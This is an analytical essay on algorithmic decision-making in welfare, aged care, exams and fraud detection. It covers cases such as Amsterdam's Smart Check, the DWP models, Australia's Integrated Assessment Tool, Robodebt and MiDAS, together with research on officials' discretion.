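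Rotterdam changed the variables in its model four times and still could not remove the bias. According to the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The city suspended the model in 2021. It later acknowledged that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and said it was working on a more transparent replacement.

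### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and picked out those an investigator should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors.

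Smart Check used 15 variables, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a model that shows how much each variable adds to a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias before using it on anyone.

The first version of the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities more often than others, although nationality wasn't an input. In response, the team reweighted the training data. For example, if investigators had found errors in 150 of 500 Western applicants' files and 250 of 500 non-Western applicants' files, counting each Western file with errors as 1.33 files and each non-Western one as 0.8 would give both groups a total of 200. Reweighting the error-free files in the same way would change their totals from 350 and 250 to 300 each.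 Both groups would then have an error rate of 40%, so the model would not learn a difference in error rates between them.

Reweighting removes the difference whether it came from biased investigators or from real differences in how often people made errors. In Amsterdam's tests, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate after reweighting.

The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. Smart Check was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was hardly better at identifying the applications that deserved investigation. The pilot had failed by the city's own standards, and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project throughout its later stages. The city stopped it that November, after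 spending roughly half a million euros.

One possible reason is that the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations. This is the same problem as drift, except that it would have been present from the first day. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish a change in the mix of people from a change in how their characteristics relate to the outcome, the second of which is harder to correct. Correcting for nationality also did not guarantee equal treatment of men and women.

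Chance may also have played a part. If the 1,600 applicants included 800 men and 800 women with correct applications, and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of them, a gap of up to three percentage points between the sexes could easily be due to chance. The real groups were smaller because some applications contained errors. A city may therefore need a much longer pilot to show that its model is fair to small groups, and during that time it would be using a model it doesn't yet know to be fair.

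### Universal Credit in the United Kingdom

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has released far less about its models than Rotterdam did. Since 2021 it has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants received 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025.

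The model refers high-risk requests to staff. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a separate transparency record, explains that staff also receive requests from a control group, and that they don't see the score or any sign that a model made the referral. Hiding this information is a good safeguard against automation bias, and the control group shows what staff find when the model hasn't chosen the cases. The department told Parliament that the model was about three times better than the control group at identifying high-risk advances (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*). Without the underlying rates, this tells us little about how many referrals are mistaken. If staff found a problem in 5% of the control group, 15% of the model's referrals would be correct, but if they found one in 25%, the figure would be 75%.

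In February 2024, an analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) of its own AI fraud detection system found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents that also showed disparities in several pilot tools, according to its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

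*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's finding that the model referred non-UK nationals more often. However, the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit says that data it saw on a visit provided assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Both can be true, because other information can act as a proxy for nationality, as it did in Amsterdam. The monitoring body couldn't publish the details because the department had classified them, so outsiders have to rely on its statement and can't test the model themselves.

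#### A model that chooses claims for review

The department also runs Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff recheck Universal Credit claims already in payment. In December 2024 it told Parliament that it did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select claims for these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In November 2026 it disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

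Only weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how both figures varied between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of the figures and stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The answer, read narrowly, is consistent with the trial, because DWP maintains that claim reviews are not fraud investigations. But the missing figures are needed to tell whether disparities in referrals reflect real differences in error.

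The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that studies the reviews, says only 21% of them find a payment error. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports the group's estimate that the department conducts over a million reviews a year. It also reports that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence or risk losing their benefit. The group also worries that a model trained on historical data could repeat the disparities of the earlier tools.

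The department answers that the model only helps select cases and that a member of staff will always make the decision. It says reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, that existing safeguards and equality standards apply to the trial, and that it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. It intends to keep some selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system.

The promise that staff will decide does not address the main complaint, since claimants go through the stress of a review before any decision. The 21% seems to describe mostly reviews that staff selected without the new model, so it is closer to a baseline that the model should beat, not evidence against it. At that rate, a million reviews find 210,000 errors and put 790,000 people through a check that finds none. If the model raised the rate to 30%, the department could find the same number of errors with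 700,000 reviews. Claimants would benefit only if the department then did fewer reviews, and one group could still end up worse off.

### Predictions with no useful action attached

Even an accurate and fair prediction can be useless if the agency has no good way to act on it. Wisconsin has a system that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that found the system had little or no effect on pupils' success. By contrast, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The programme advised students as well as warning staff, so the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

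The DWP has a more promising model of this kind, which identifies child maintenance arrangements likely to break down so that caseworkers can step in before payments stop. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. A mistaken flag probably leads to little more than an unnecessary phone call to a family.

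Rotterdam's response was less suited to what its model predicted. The city said it aimed to discover changes in people's circumstances before incorrect benefits ran on for too long, and it acknowledged that many violations came from a reporting procedure that recipients did not understand. For those people, a clearer form or a reminder in their own language might have prevented the error. But a model that predicts violations does not distinguish someone who needs help with a form from someone who is hiding income, and the city investigated people with high scores.

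### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that careless design is not the only cause of such failures. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Models used to find existing errors in claims fall slightly outside this definition, but most of the objections apply to them too.

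They make seven objections. Several describe faults that appear in the cases above: the recorded target differs from what the agency cares about, the training data differ from the people the model will judge, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They also argue that technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance between groups, which fits Amsterdam's experience. The remaining objections are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that people change their behaviour to suit the model, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the time automation saves.

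Developers usually justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential applications and concluded that the objections undermine those claims. They think anyone who proposes such a system should have to show how it avoids each problem, though they don't argue that every such system must be wrong.

Officials share several of these faults. A caseworker also learns whom to suspect from cases that someone chose to investigate, often after a tip or a hunch. That knowledge can go out of date when the rules change, and a caseworker who trusts a certain kind of claimant will never discover that the trust is misplaced. Officials can't foresee a job loss any better than a model can. Liu and colleagues therefore stress what Johnson and Zhang call the bureaucratic counterfactual, meaning what the agency would do without the model.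 In American housing assistance, the alternative was often a list of priority categories that mixed medical need with local ties and old ideas about who deserves help.

Models are also easier to examine than caseworkers' decisions. Lighthouse Reports could relabel 12,707 people as women in the data and score them again in an afternoon, but no one can rerun a caseworker's past decisions with the gender changed. Some of the bias that auditors find in a model may have been present in officials' decisions for years without anyone measuring it.

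The reply works best against the objections about data and predictability. It is less convincing on contestability, because a claimant can at least ask an official for a reason and offer a missing fact. Officials can also pursue several aims at once and explain a form that a claimant has misunderstood. An agency that drops a model can check people at random or use a simple published rule instead of relying on officials' hunches.

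It therefore seems reasonable for the agency to bear the burden of proof when a flag leads to an intrusive step such as a home visit. To meet that burden, the agency would need to compare the model's selections with those of its officials and with a random draw, and report the results for each group. Weaker evidence may be enough for a model that prompts a helpful phone call.

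## Official inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Outsiders often learn how an automated system worked only after it has harmed enough people to prompt an official inquiry. A royal commission or parliamentary committee can question the people who made the choices and obtain emails and legal advice that a code auditor never sees. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of why an agency built a system as it did and who knew about its faults.

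Official inquiries are weak evidence of how common faults in automated decisions are, because they begin with failures. A system that works tolerably, as New Zealand's automatic approval of accident claims seems to, is unlikely to prompt an inquiry. Inquiries can count a machine's wrong decisions, but they usually can't establish how many of the same cases officials would have got wrong. Anyone who looks for ignored warnings after a disaster will probably find some, since staff also warn about projects that turn out fine.

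### How Australia sets home care funding

Since 1 November 2025, the Australian government has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much support older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm converts them into one of eight levels, each with its own budget. A separate algorithm decides how urgent the case is. The assessor can't change either result. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, the annual budgets range from A$10,731 to A$78,106, and placing someone one level too low can cost them between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

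A delegate, a person with legal authority to approve care, still formally decides each level, but must by law follow prescribed criteria. This is close to Meehl's idea of using clinicians as observers for a formula.

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and support. Suppose two men both need help to shower. One has a daughter who helps him every morning, so the second layer should give him less funding than the other man. If the other man also has a condition that complicates his care, the third layer may widen the gap.

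The department describes the algorithm as guided by a set of rules, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it similarly. But the third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights are normally estimated from data. The government put the first two layers into law in the Aged Care Rules 2025 but left out the equations, so a person who read the Rules closely still couldn't work out their own level.

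In October 2025 an official in the department told colleagues that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called it a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both had a point, because an expert can read a regression equation, but only if the department provides it. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

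### Building and testing the tool

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. To turn answers into levels, it also needed a target variable. The best target would be how well people fare with a given amount of care, but the Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone studied this. Instead, experts used the answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The resulting algorithm estimates what experts would recommend, much as Canada's visa model estimates what an officer would decide. If the experts underestimated the care that dementia requires, the algorithm will probably underestimate it too.

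The same article argues that errors compound because the tool includes eleven clinical tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eleven would be right for only 57% of people. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because assessors use only the tests a person seems to need, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

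The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department. Assessors used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales in under 3% of assessments each, or for fewer than about 660 people per scale. Most people probably didn't meet the criteria for these tests. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Critics worry that the algorithm underestimates cognitive needs, and limited data could be one reason, though nobody has shown that it is.

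Taylor Fry did not review the model itself. In forming its opinion, the firm took into account that a human might still make the final funding decision. It did not assess whether the system could work without a human, which it treated as outside its review. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine funding.

The department can argue that it did this. It told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, when assessors could still override the tool, had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had dealt with earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Still, the overrides from that year could be valuable evidence if researchers followed up the people whose assessments were overridden.

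### Why assessors lost the override

Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The software still has an override function, described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026). But the department told assessors to use it only for short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care, and not, for example, to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department made no exception for First Nations people, though it told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests within the tool.

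The department gave a legal reason and a practical one. The legal reason was that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and leave no room for a different one. That explains why an assessor must comply, but not why the government wrote the Rules that way.

The practical reason was that the department wants people with similar needs to get the same funding, and it points out that the money is limited. This is a serious argument, given how widely officials' judgements differ in other programmes. Assessors who meet people at home also have more reason to raise a level than to lower it, so letting them override the algorithm freely would probably increase spending. If the budget is fixed, other people would then wait longer. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human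 Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The same article reports an MP's claim that the government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which weakens the argument from scarcity. The government could also allow assessors a limited number of overrides, or check a sample of the overrides they make.

Even without the override, an assessor can influence the result by answering a doubtful question in the person's favour, as Spanish police officers who use VioGén can. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have moved into the interview, where no override log will record it. The quality of the answers also depends on who asks the questions. The Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

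### What the review figures can tell us

People who disagree with their level can ask the department to review it. By July 2026, reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 came from people who had no legal right to ask. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, or 24% of all those they were asked to review.

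Neither figure measures how often the tool is wrong. People whose level is too high have no reason to complain. Others may not know they can ask, or may be too ill to send a written request within 28 days. Some of the 215 may have withdrawn because a new assessment solved the problem, and others may have given up.

A hypothetical example shows how little the 59% reveals. It assumes that reviewers change every level that is too low and no others.

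| | 20% of levels too low | 2% of levels too low |
|---|---|---|
| People given a level | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People whose level is too low | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, people who ask for a review | 100 | 100 |
| Other people who ask for a review | 70 | 70 |
| Share of reviewed decisions changed | 59% | 59% |

The tool is ten times as likely to underestimate someone's needs in the first column as in the second. The review figures are identical because one in 200 people with a good case asks for a review in the first column, compared with one in 20 in the second.

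Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that review requests rose nearly sixfold. A worse tool would produce such a rise, but losing the override would too, even with an equally good tool, because assessors could no longer settle disagreements on the spot. The Rules presumably bind reviewers as well, so many successful reviews may have corrected an answer in the assessment without questioning the formula.

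To measure the error rate, the department could ask two clinicians to reassess each person in a random sample, without seeing the algorithm's result or each other's.

### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Ombudsman's investigation also started from complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that the Ombudsman was not directly investigating the algorithm. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, objected in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that he risked missing the central issue.

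In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the system had led to unfair outcomes. He did not test whether the levels were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one, so the report does not establish how often unfair outcomes occurred. He had firmer evidence on how the department ran the system. He found that it had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment and had not adequately explained how answers produce results. According to Orange City Life, he also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

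Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The government accepted six of his ten recommendations but did not adopt this one (*Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes*, The Weekly Times, 2026). From 11 January 2027, it will instead offer an escalation route for people whose complex conditions the tool can't properly assess. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable, and a departmental delegate can then allow a different, clinically informed approach.

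The two proposals would help different people. Someone with motor neurone disease, which can progress quickly, might qualify for the escalation route because their needs may soon exceed those they reported, but someone with common conditions whose level is one step too low probably won't. The route should at least leave a central record of cases where assessors thought the tool had failed, which would be useful if the department followed them up.

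The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defends the system as fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. He says the median wait for an assessment is now under a month, down from as long as ten months, but this compares a typical wait with one of the longest. The audit office put the average at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, excluding assessments in hospital. Waits may well have fallen, but removing the override is unlikely to be the reason, because a person still carries out every assessment.

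A Senate committee reached much the same conclusion as the Ombudsman in an interim report on the home care programme. It made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate people's needs. The committee relied partly on voluntary submissions, including one from the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the government's own watchdog for the sector. *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several problems that are hastening older people's decline. The watchdog's view deserves weight, though it isn't a measurement of the tool's effect. The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

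The clearest faults so far are in the law and in the department's preparation. Nobody has measured how good the predictions are. If assessors could override the tool, they would surely correct some of its mistakes, but no one knows how many new ones they would make.

Another Australian system left out discretion that the law gave officials. From 2022, officials were supposed to decide whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment after a missed obligation, but nobody added that step to the system, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* (iTnews) reports that the error went undetected for about 17 months, and that officials then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The government is now moving to regulate automated decisions more generally (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*), while its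 disability insurance scheme is moving towards computer-guided budgets (Healthed, *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*).

### Robodebt

In February 2026 an Australian MP asked the minister whether the aged care reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The MP was alluding to Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed money back from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits.

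A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme averaged the recorded income across the fortnights. If the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme treated this average as their actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly declares no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights without work. It bills the person A$5,525, although they owe nothing.

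In 2021 the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt went wrong because it used a rule that assumed steady earnings, and the law didn't permit the government to raise debts on that basis. The scheme made no statistical prediction. An official with the payslips could have seen the mistake in minutes, but would still have sent the same bill, more slowly, if instructed to average the income. Automation greatly increased the damage by raising the number of checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

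Some officials saw the problem but lacked the authority to stop the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging didn't accord with the law. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior staff that the agency was claiming money people didn't owe. The scheme continued for more than two years after her warning.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

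From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model fitted to earlier cases to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The worst harm came after selection. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and was €300 short on its own payments could have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019.

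In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which held the administration, the legislature and the courts responsible for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The model, like Rotterdam's, helped determine who came under suspicion, and its use of nationality was a fault in the prediction. Officials and judges interpreted the law in a way that turned small errors into ruinous debts. Human investigators also pursued all the clients of certain childcare agencies, so some families got into trouble regardless of their scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm would have occurred without the model.

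Officials reviewed high-scoring files, but according to Amnesty International they didn't learn why the model had scored them highly, and the strict recovery policy left them little room for leniency. In 2017 the tax administration's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

### England's exam grades in 2020

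When the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams in 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked teachers to grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For larger A-level groups, its formula used the rankings but not the grades. It used a school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, to estimate how many of each grade the school should receive, then gave out the grades in rank order.

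If the formula allowed two A grades in a class of 20, the pupil in third place got a B at best, however good their work was. Pupils in very small groups kept the grades their teachers had given them, because the school's past results were too few to be reliable. This tended to benefit private schools, which have more small classes.

Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grade if it was higher. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent watchdog, reviewed the episode in 2021 and concluded that it would always have been extremely difficult to secure public confidence in a grading model in those circumstances. It also found that Ofqual had done too little to test whether the public would accept one.

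Ofqual's formula got some individual pupils' grades wrong, largely because it was meant to keep national results comparable with other years. A formula can do that and still be wrong about an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results, an error that the pupil's teacher could have caught.

But once the government accepted teachers' judgement, about 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019, so grades were not comparable between the two years. It might have been better to use the formula to hold the overall distribution steady and let teachers present evidence for a limited number of exceptional pupils.

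### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to determine that people had committed fraud, without an official considering the case. The system checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year, so weeks without work looked like weeks of undeclared earnings.

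MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer in time, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. In 2022 the state's supreme court confirmed that victims could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

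The fault lay mainly in the rules. A mismatch may be a good reason to question someone, but failing to reply is poor evidence of intent to deceive. An official who had to establish intent would probably have telephoned some of these people or noticed that they had never opened the message.

The agency's own review reassessed 62,784 fraud findings and, unusually, allows a rough comparison between those made with and without staff involvement. The computer made 40,195 of the findings alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong.

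The gap may exaggerate what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, which would have been easier to judge. Even if the whole gap was due to the staff, giving them all 40,195 of the computer's cases would still have left about 17,700 false findings, down from about 34,200.

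## Interviews and surveys on what judgement officials contribute

Michigan's review counted how often staff were wrong about fraud, but didn't establish what information staff had about a claimant that the computer lacked. Officials' reasons are often not recorded, so researchers have to interview officials and watch them work. Researchers learn what officials believe they contribute, which may differ from what they actually contribute.

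### Officials who make policy

Much of this research starts from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. Lipsky argues that these workers' decisions and routines together effectively become public policy. For example, if a law offers an emergency grant to everyone in hardship, but busy caseworkers mention it only to people who ask, the policy in practice is to help only those who ask.

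In Lipsky's account, these officials are trained to respond to each person but have too many cases to do so, so they cope by sorting people into types. Their shortcuts can be fair, but at worst they lead to favouritism and stereotyping, and a client who insists on their rights risks annoying the person who will decide the case. Lipsky blames the conditions of the work and still thinks that teaching, policing and judging need people. An agency that keeps its officials should therefore expect judgements made under a heavy caseload, which may be much cruder than those the same people could make with more time.

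### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this discretion when Dutch agencies introduced computers. Officials in the student grants department used to judge each applicant's talent and need. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

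The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s. At first they stored information and printed decisions, but as they took over more steps, the department had to formalise more of the assessment. Bovens and Zouridis argue that in the most automated agencies, discretion has moved to the system analysts and software designers, who decide in advance how the agency will treat everyone. A designer who wanted to give girls less would have to write that into the software, where a colleague or an auditor could find it. But a designer, who may never meet a student, can make a mistake that affects all of them.

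Their account is about rule-based systems. A statistical model fitted to the old grant decisions would have predicted smaller grants for girls without anyone choosing that rule.

### Two studies of child welfare workers

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline, about five years after the county introduced its screening tool. They spent roughly 37.5 hours there, asking staff to think aloud as they worked and interviewing them afterwards. They saw screeners make 7 recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. Much of their evidence therefore comes from what workers said about other cases.

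Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, interviewed 20 people at another American child welfare agency and observed 55 of its meetings. Staff there used several scoring tools. State rules required one of them, CANS, which scores a child's mental health needs and recommends a level of foster care. The agency itself developed another, 7ei, as a guide for teams to discuss a family's situation and follow its progress. Neither tool makes a statistical prediction in the sense used here, but their use shows how officials respond to formulas that leave them different amounts of freedom.

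### What contextual judgement covers

Contextual judgement is an official's use of facts, aims or meanings missing from the model's data. At its simplest, it means noticing a missing fact. In one Allegheny case, the tool gave a low score, but staff sent an investigator because of what the caller had said about a relative who was visiting the child. The county could add a field for visitors, but someone would still have to find out about them, and the next case may depend on some other fact that has no field.

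Officials also spot incorrect records. A screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a score that seemed high mainly because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Better data could prevent many such errors, and an automatic match with jail records might catch them more reliably than a busy screener. Records that are accurate but misleading are harder to detect automatically. Workers described "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute keep reporting each other to the hotline. Each report is real and tends to raise the score, but it may reflect the dispute more than any danger to the child.

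A risk score doesn't show whether an action would help, so officials have to judge that themselves. A programme director told Saxena and colleagues that the agency used to send every family to the same parenting classes and therapy, which had failed, and that its teams now look for a family's central problem, such as a parent's low self-esteem. Randomised trials could supply part of this judgement by showing which families benefit from which service, but devising a plan for a particular family is an open-ended task of the kind Meehl left to clinicians. Risk scores in job centres have the same limitation. According to *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), nobody has properly argued that a predicted risk of long-term unemployment reliably indicates how well a programme would work.

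Some judgements are about hardship or fairness. Dutch officials had to decide whether a student's parents counted as unwilling to pay, which affected whether the department deducted the parents' expected contribution from the grant. More data could show how little money the student had, but not how far the state should make up for uncooperative parents. Legislators can settle that in a rule, which software can apply. Hardships that the legislators didn't foresee need a person's judgement, provided the law allows an exception.

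Officials also gather information by asking questions. Allegheny's screeners talk to callers and others connected with a family, and use what they hear to work out a caller's motives or whether a cultural misunderstanding led to a report. A fixed form collects answers only to the questions its designer thought of. Language models can now ask sensible follow-up questions, so this work may not always require a person, though some callers might tell a person more than they would tell a model.

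Explaining a decision is hard for an official who doesn't agree with it. One Allegheny supervisor sometimes ordered investigations against their own judgement because the score was high, then struggled to justify them to the caseworkers who carried them out and couldn't see the score. Several workers wanted to see the facts that raised a score, and software could list them. But a person would still have to respond if a parent objected that one of those facts was irrelevant.

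Finally, officials can tell the agency that a rule doesn't work. Allegheny's tool did not originally use the caller's allegations. Workers asked the county to include them, and in 2018 it added broad categories of allegation to the model. Monitoring might have shown that some scores were inaccurate, but the workers could say what was missing. Such feedback helps only if managers listen. Workers who later sent comments through the tool said that the replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some stopped commenting.

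### What workers said and what they did

De-Arteaga and colleagues had proposed that workers coped with wrong scores by comparing them with other information, and the observations in Allegheny support this explanation. But workers' accounts of their own decisions were not always accurate. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. While a researcher watched, the same screener switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

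Workers were also partly wrong about the formula. The county had deliberately told them little about it so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs. They tried to work it out by betting on scores before running the tool and by rerunning cases with a family member left out. They correctly concluded that earlier reports raised the score. Many also believed that having more people in a report raised it, but additional children lowered it, other things being equal. A worker who discounts a high score because a family has many children may therefore be correcting for an error that the formula doesn't make.

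Some overrides, and some failures to override, had little to do with the child. County analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers said they agreed with scores against their own judgement so that they wouldn't be accused of not using the tool. One supervisor closed a report with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. The supervisor was using contextual judgement, since the formula didn't include caseworkers' workload, but was not judging the child's safety.

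Some workers used the score to check their own prejudices. One said that concern about a dirty house might be a moral judgement about a family from another culture, and that the score deserved more weight in such cases.

Kawakami and colleagues didn't follow up the children, so their examples can't show whether the overrides were right. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm could presumably also have given a reason for each decision. Interviews are better evidence of what officials know than of how well they use it.

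### Benefits offices and job centres

Benefits caseworkers may have to use their judgement in handling the software they work with. For *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Jennifer Raso interviewed caseworkers in Ontario's social assistance programme, which had introduced software to manage benefits. The caseworkers described working around the software to get it to issue the payments they thought a client should receive.

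Predictive accuracy seems to be a weak reason for keeping caseworkers in job centres. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites comparisons in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment more accurately than caseworkers, though German job centres still rely on caseworkers for this assessment. But caseworkers may not see prediction as their main contribution. Kawakami and colleagues describe workshops that Holten Møller and colleagues ran with job placement caseworkers, data scientists and developers. The data scientists focused on predicting who would stay unemployed, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support.

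An agency can use such predictions without replacing advisers. The employment service in Flanders has used risk scores only to help staff decide whom to contact first. A wrong score there delays a phone call, and the adviser still has to find out what the person needs.

In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that automation restricts officials most in employment services, where decisions were already standardised, and least in policing. The ranking is plausible, but the review includes only four studies of employment services and one of policing.

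In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles and suggested that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The Dutch grants department illustrates both effects. Under a fixed rule, girls would have received the same grant as boys, but no official would have phoned a student to ask how things were going.

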